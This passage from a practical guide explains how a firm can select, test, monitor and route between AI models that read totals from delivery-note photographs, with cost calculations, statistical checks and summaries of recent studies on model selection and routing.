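Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets with stored answers from 156 models. It needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest rival method to find the best model. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, it needed 32% to 38% fewer to find a model within 1% of the best. Stopping early is risky, though, because when the method had enough labels to find the best VQAv2 model in 70% of trials, the worst 5% of its choices were still at least 9.2% below the best score. When it had enough to find the best model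 in 90% of trials, that gap fell to 0.6%.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that its method often needs fewer than 25 labels, but the method is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) covers requests that arrive one at a time and reports that its method needs up to 71.67% fewer labels than other methods. This second method would suit the firm if it wanted to start using several models straight away and narrow the choice as notes came in.

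Labels chosen this way can show which model is best but not how good it is, because they come from the harder photographs. The selection also misses notes that every model misreads in the same way. The firm still needs a random sample to estimate how many wrong totals will reach its accounts. Select-LLM assumes the labels are reliable, and one mistake matters more among 50 labels than among 1,000.

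### Weighing the errors

The test should record whether each answer is right, wrong or a refusal. If *r* is the number of refusals and *w* the number of wrong totals, the cost of a model's failures is

$$C = c_r\,r + c_w\,w$$

In the earlier example of error costs, the more accurate model A got 35 totals wrong per 1,000 notes and refused 5, while model B got 10 wrong and refused 50. B makes 25 fewer errors but refuses 45 more notes, so it is the better choice whenever a wrong total costs more than 1.8 times as much as a refusal (45/25). The firm's own ratio is 40 (€20 to €0.50), so B would still be the better choice even if either cost estimate were badly wrong.

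Before choosing B, the firm should see whether it can make A more cautious. Suppose the firm writes a new prompt instructing A to refuse when in doubt, and A's results change to 930 right, 55 refused and 15 wrong. The cost of A's failures falls from €702.50 to €327.50, which is still higher than B's €225.

A simple check after the model has answered might help more than either choice. The firm knows roughly what each order was worth, so its program could send any total that looks wrong to a clerk. If this caught 80% of the wrong totals, A's failures with its original prompt would cost €156.50, less than B's without the check. With the check, B's would cost €69. (These figures leave out the clerk's time on correct totals that the program flags by mistake.)

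Costly errors are rare, which makes them hard to measure. If a model gets no totals wrong on 300 photographs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 500 wrong totals a year. In general, zero errors in *n* trials gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. To compare two models by cost, the firm can calculate the difference in cost for each photograph and put a confidence interval around the average difference.

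### A live trial and later retests

Before relying on the winning model, the firm should have it read incoming notes for two weeks while the clerks keep entering the totals themselves. At 200 notes a day, that gives 2,000 comparisons, and someone needs to check only the disagreements. The clerks shouldn't see the model's answer first, or they may accept it without reading the note. The trial can also reveal problems that a stored test set can't, such as slow replies on Monday mornings or a new phone that saves photographs in another format.

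The firm should pin the version by using the model's exact dated name, because the provider can point a general name to a newer model. Providers eventually retire pinned versions, so the firm needs to know how much notice it will get, but it can keep a downloadable model for as long as it likes.

After the launch, a clerk could check 100 random notes each month. If 1% of totals are normally wrong, five or more errors would occur by chance in only about 0.3% of months, so finding that many justifies an investigation.

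The firm can also rerun a fixed set of old photographs to see whether the service has changed. It first needs to know how much the answers vary when the service has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and sets the limits for an acceptable difference in advance. If two runs in the same week differ on 2 of 100 photographs and next month's run differs on 9, the firm should ask the host what it has changed.

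A full retest makes sense when:

- the provider retires or replaces the version
- the firm changes the host, prompt or image size
- the delivery notes get a new layout
- the monthly check finds too many errors
- a new model is much cheaper or clearly ahead on a relevant table

A retest can reuse the old photographs. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that the current model's score on the photographs that helped select it is probably too high. This makes a new model look slightly worse, so reusing the photographs makes the firm less likely to switch by mistake. It also saves money, because the firm already has the current model's answers. With a budget of 256 model calls, the firm can make 256 comparisons on old photographs but only 128 on new ones, where both models have to answer.

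Chen and Li recommend a one-sided exact test. If the new model corrects 12 of the old model's errors and adds 4 new ones, the firm could switch, because a result at least this favorable would occur only 3.8% of the time if the two models were equally accurate. In an experiment on sorting bank customers' messages, which mixed good updates with harmful ones, their rule was 16.8 points more accurate than always updating and 5.4 points more accurate than never updating. It wasn't clearly more accurate than a well-designed test on new items. The test's guarantee also requires that nobody used the old test results to develop the update. If the firm had used those photographs to adjust the new model's prompt, it would need new ones for the test.

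### Routing between models

The firm can use several models with a router, a program that selects which model should answer each request. Arena trained a router, Max, on more than 5 million votes, and the first version reached the top of the overall text table with a score of 1500. According to Arena (2026), Max has also handled images since 5 May 2026.

On Vision Arena, Max scored 3 points above the best model available to it and was more than 20 seconds faster. Arena reports that Max sent 62% of the prompts to a single model, gpt-5.2-chat-latest. A 3-point lead corresponds to winning about 504 of 1,000 decided battles, so the speed is the more noticeable benefit. Max learned from votes, so it probably favors models that write long answers, as the voters did, and its score doesn't show whether it picks models that read a crossed-out total correctly. Arena also updates Max from time to time,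 so a test result may not hold for long. If a router can send a note to any of ten models, all ten have to meet the firm's privacy requirements.

Research on routers for images also finds more savings than gains in accuracy. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *VL-RouterBench*, compared routers that chose among 17 models on 30,540 questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
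| Best single model | 78.01% | $2.72 |
| Most accurate router in the main comparison | 78.09% | $1.23 |
| Router with the best balance of cost and accuracy | 77.52% | $1.04 |
| Perfect routing | 95.60% | $0.37 |

One variant in a side experiment reached 81.81%, but at $3.32 it cost more than the best single model. Perfect routing, which means choosing with hindsight the cheapest model that got each question right, reached 95.60%. That figure overstates what a router could achieve, because with 17 models, one will often be right by luck. The test also used clean images, and Huang and colleagues say it may overestimate how well routers perform on poor ones.

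Ma, Lai and Ye (2026) found in *MMR-Bench* that routing could match or exceed the best single model at about a third of its cost. But routers given only the text of the question sent too many images with dense text or charts to weak models. The firm asks the same question about every note, so such a router would be useless to it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routers that do worse when requests differ from their training data, and others that choose the most expensive model too often once the budget allows it.

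A cascade would suit the firm better. A cheap model reads every note, and a stronger model rereads only those that the first refuses or whose totals look wrong. If the models cost €0.002 and €0.02 per note and 10% of notes reach the second, the average cost is €0.004 per note. The firm should test the cascade as another candidate, since notes that the cheap model misreads confidently may never reach the stronger one.

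### When a full test isn't worth it

A test pays for itself if the better choice saves more than the test costs. Suppose the week's work costs €2,500 and, without it, there is a one-in-three chance that the firm would pick model A instead of B. B saves €477.50 per 1,000 notes. At 50,000 notes a year, the expected saving is about €8,000 in the first year, so the test is clearly worthwhile. At 1,000 notes a year, the expected saving is about €160.

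The smaller firm could try two or three models on 50 notes, discard any that make obvious mistakes and take the cheapest of the rest. A model that gets every total right on 50 notes could still have an error rate of up to about 6%, so a clerk should keep checking the results.

A short trial is also enough if a person checks every answer, or if errors are easy to fix, as with captions for an internal photo archive. Even if only one model meets the firm's requirements, the firm needs to test it on a random sample of its own notes to find out whether it is good enough to use.
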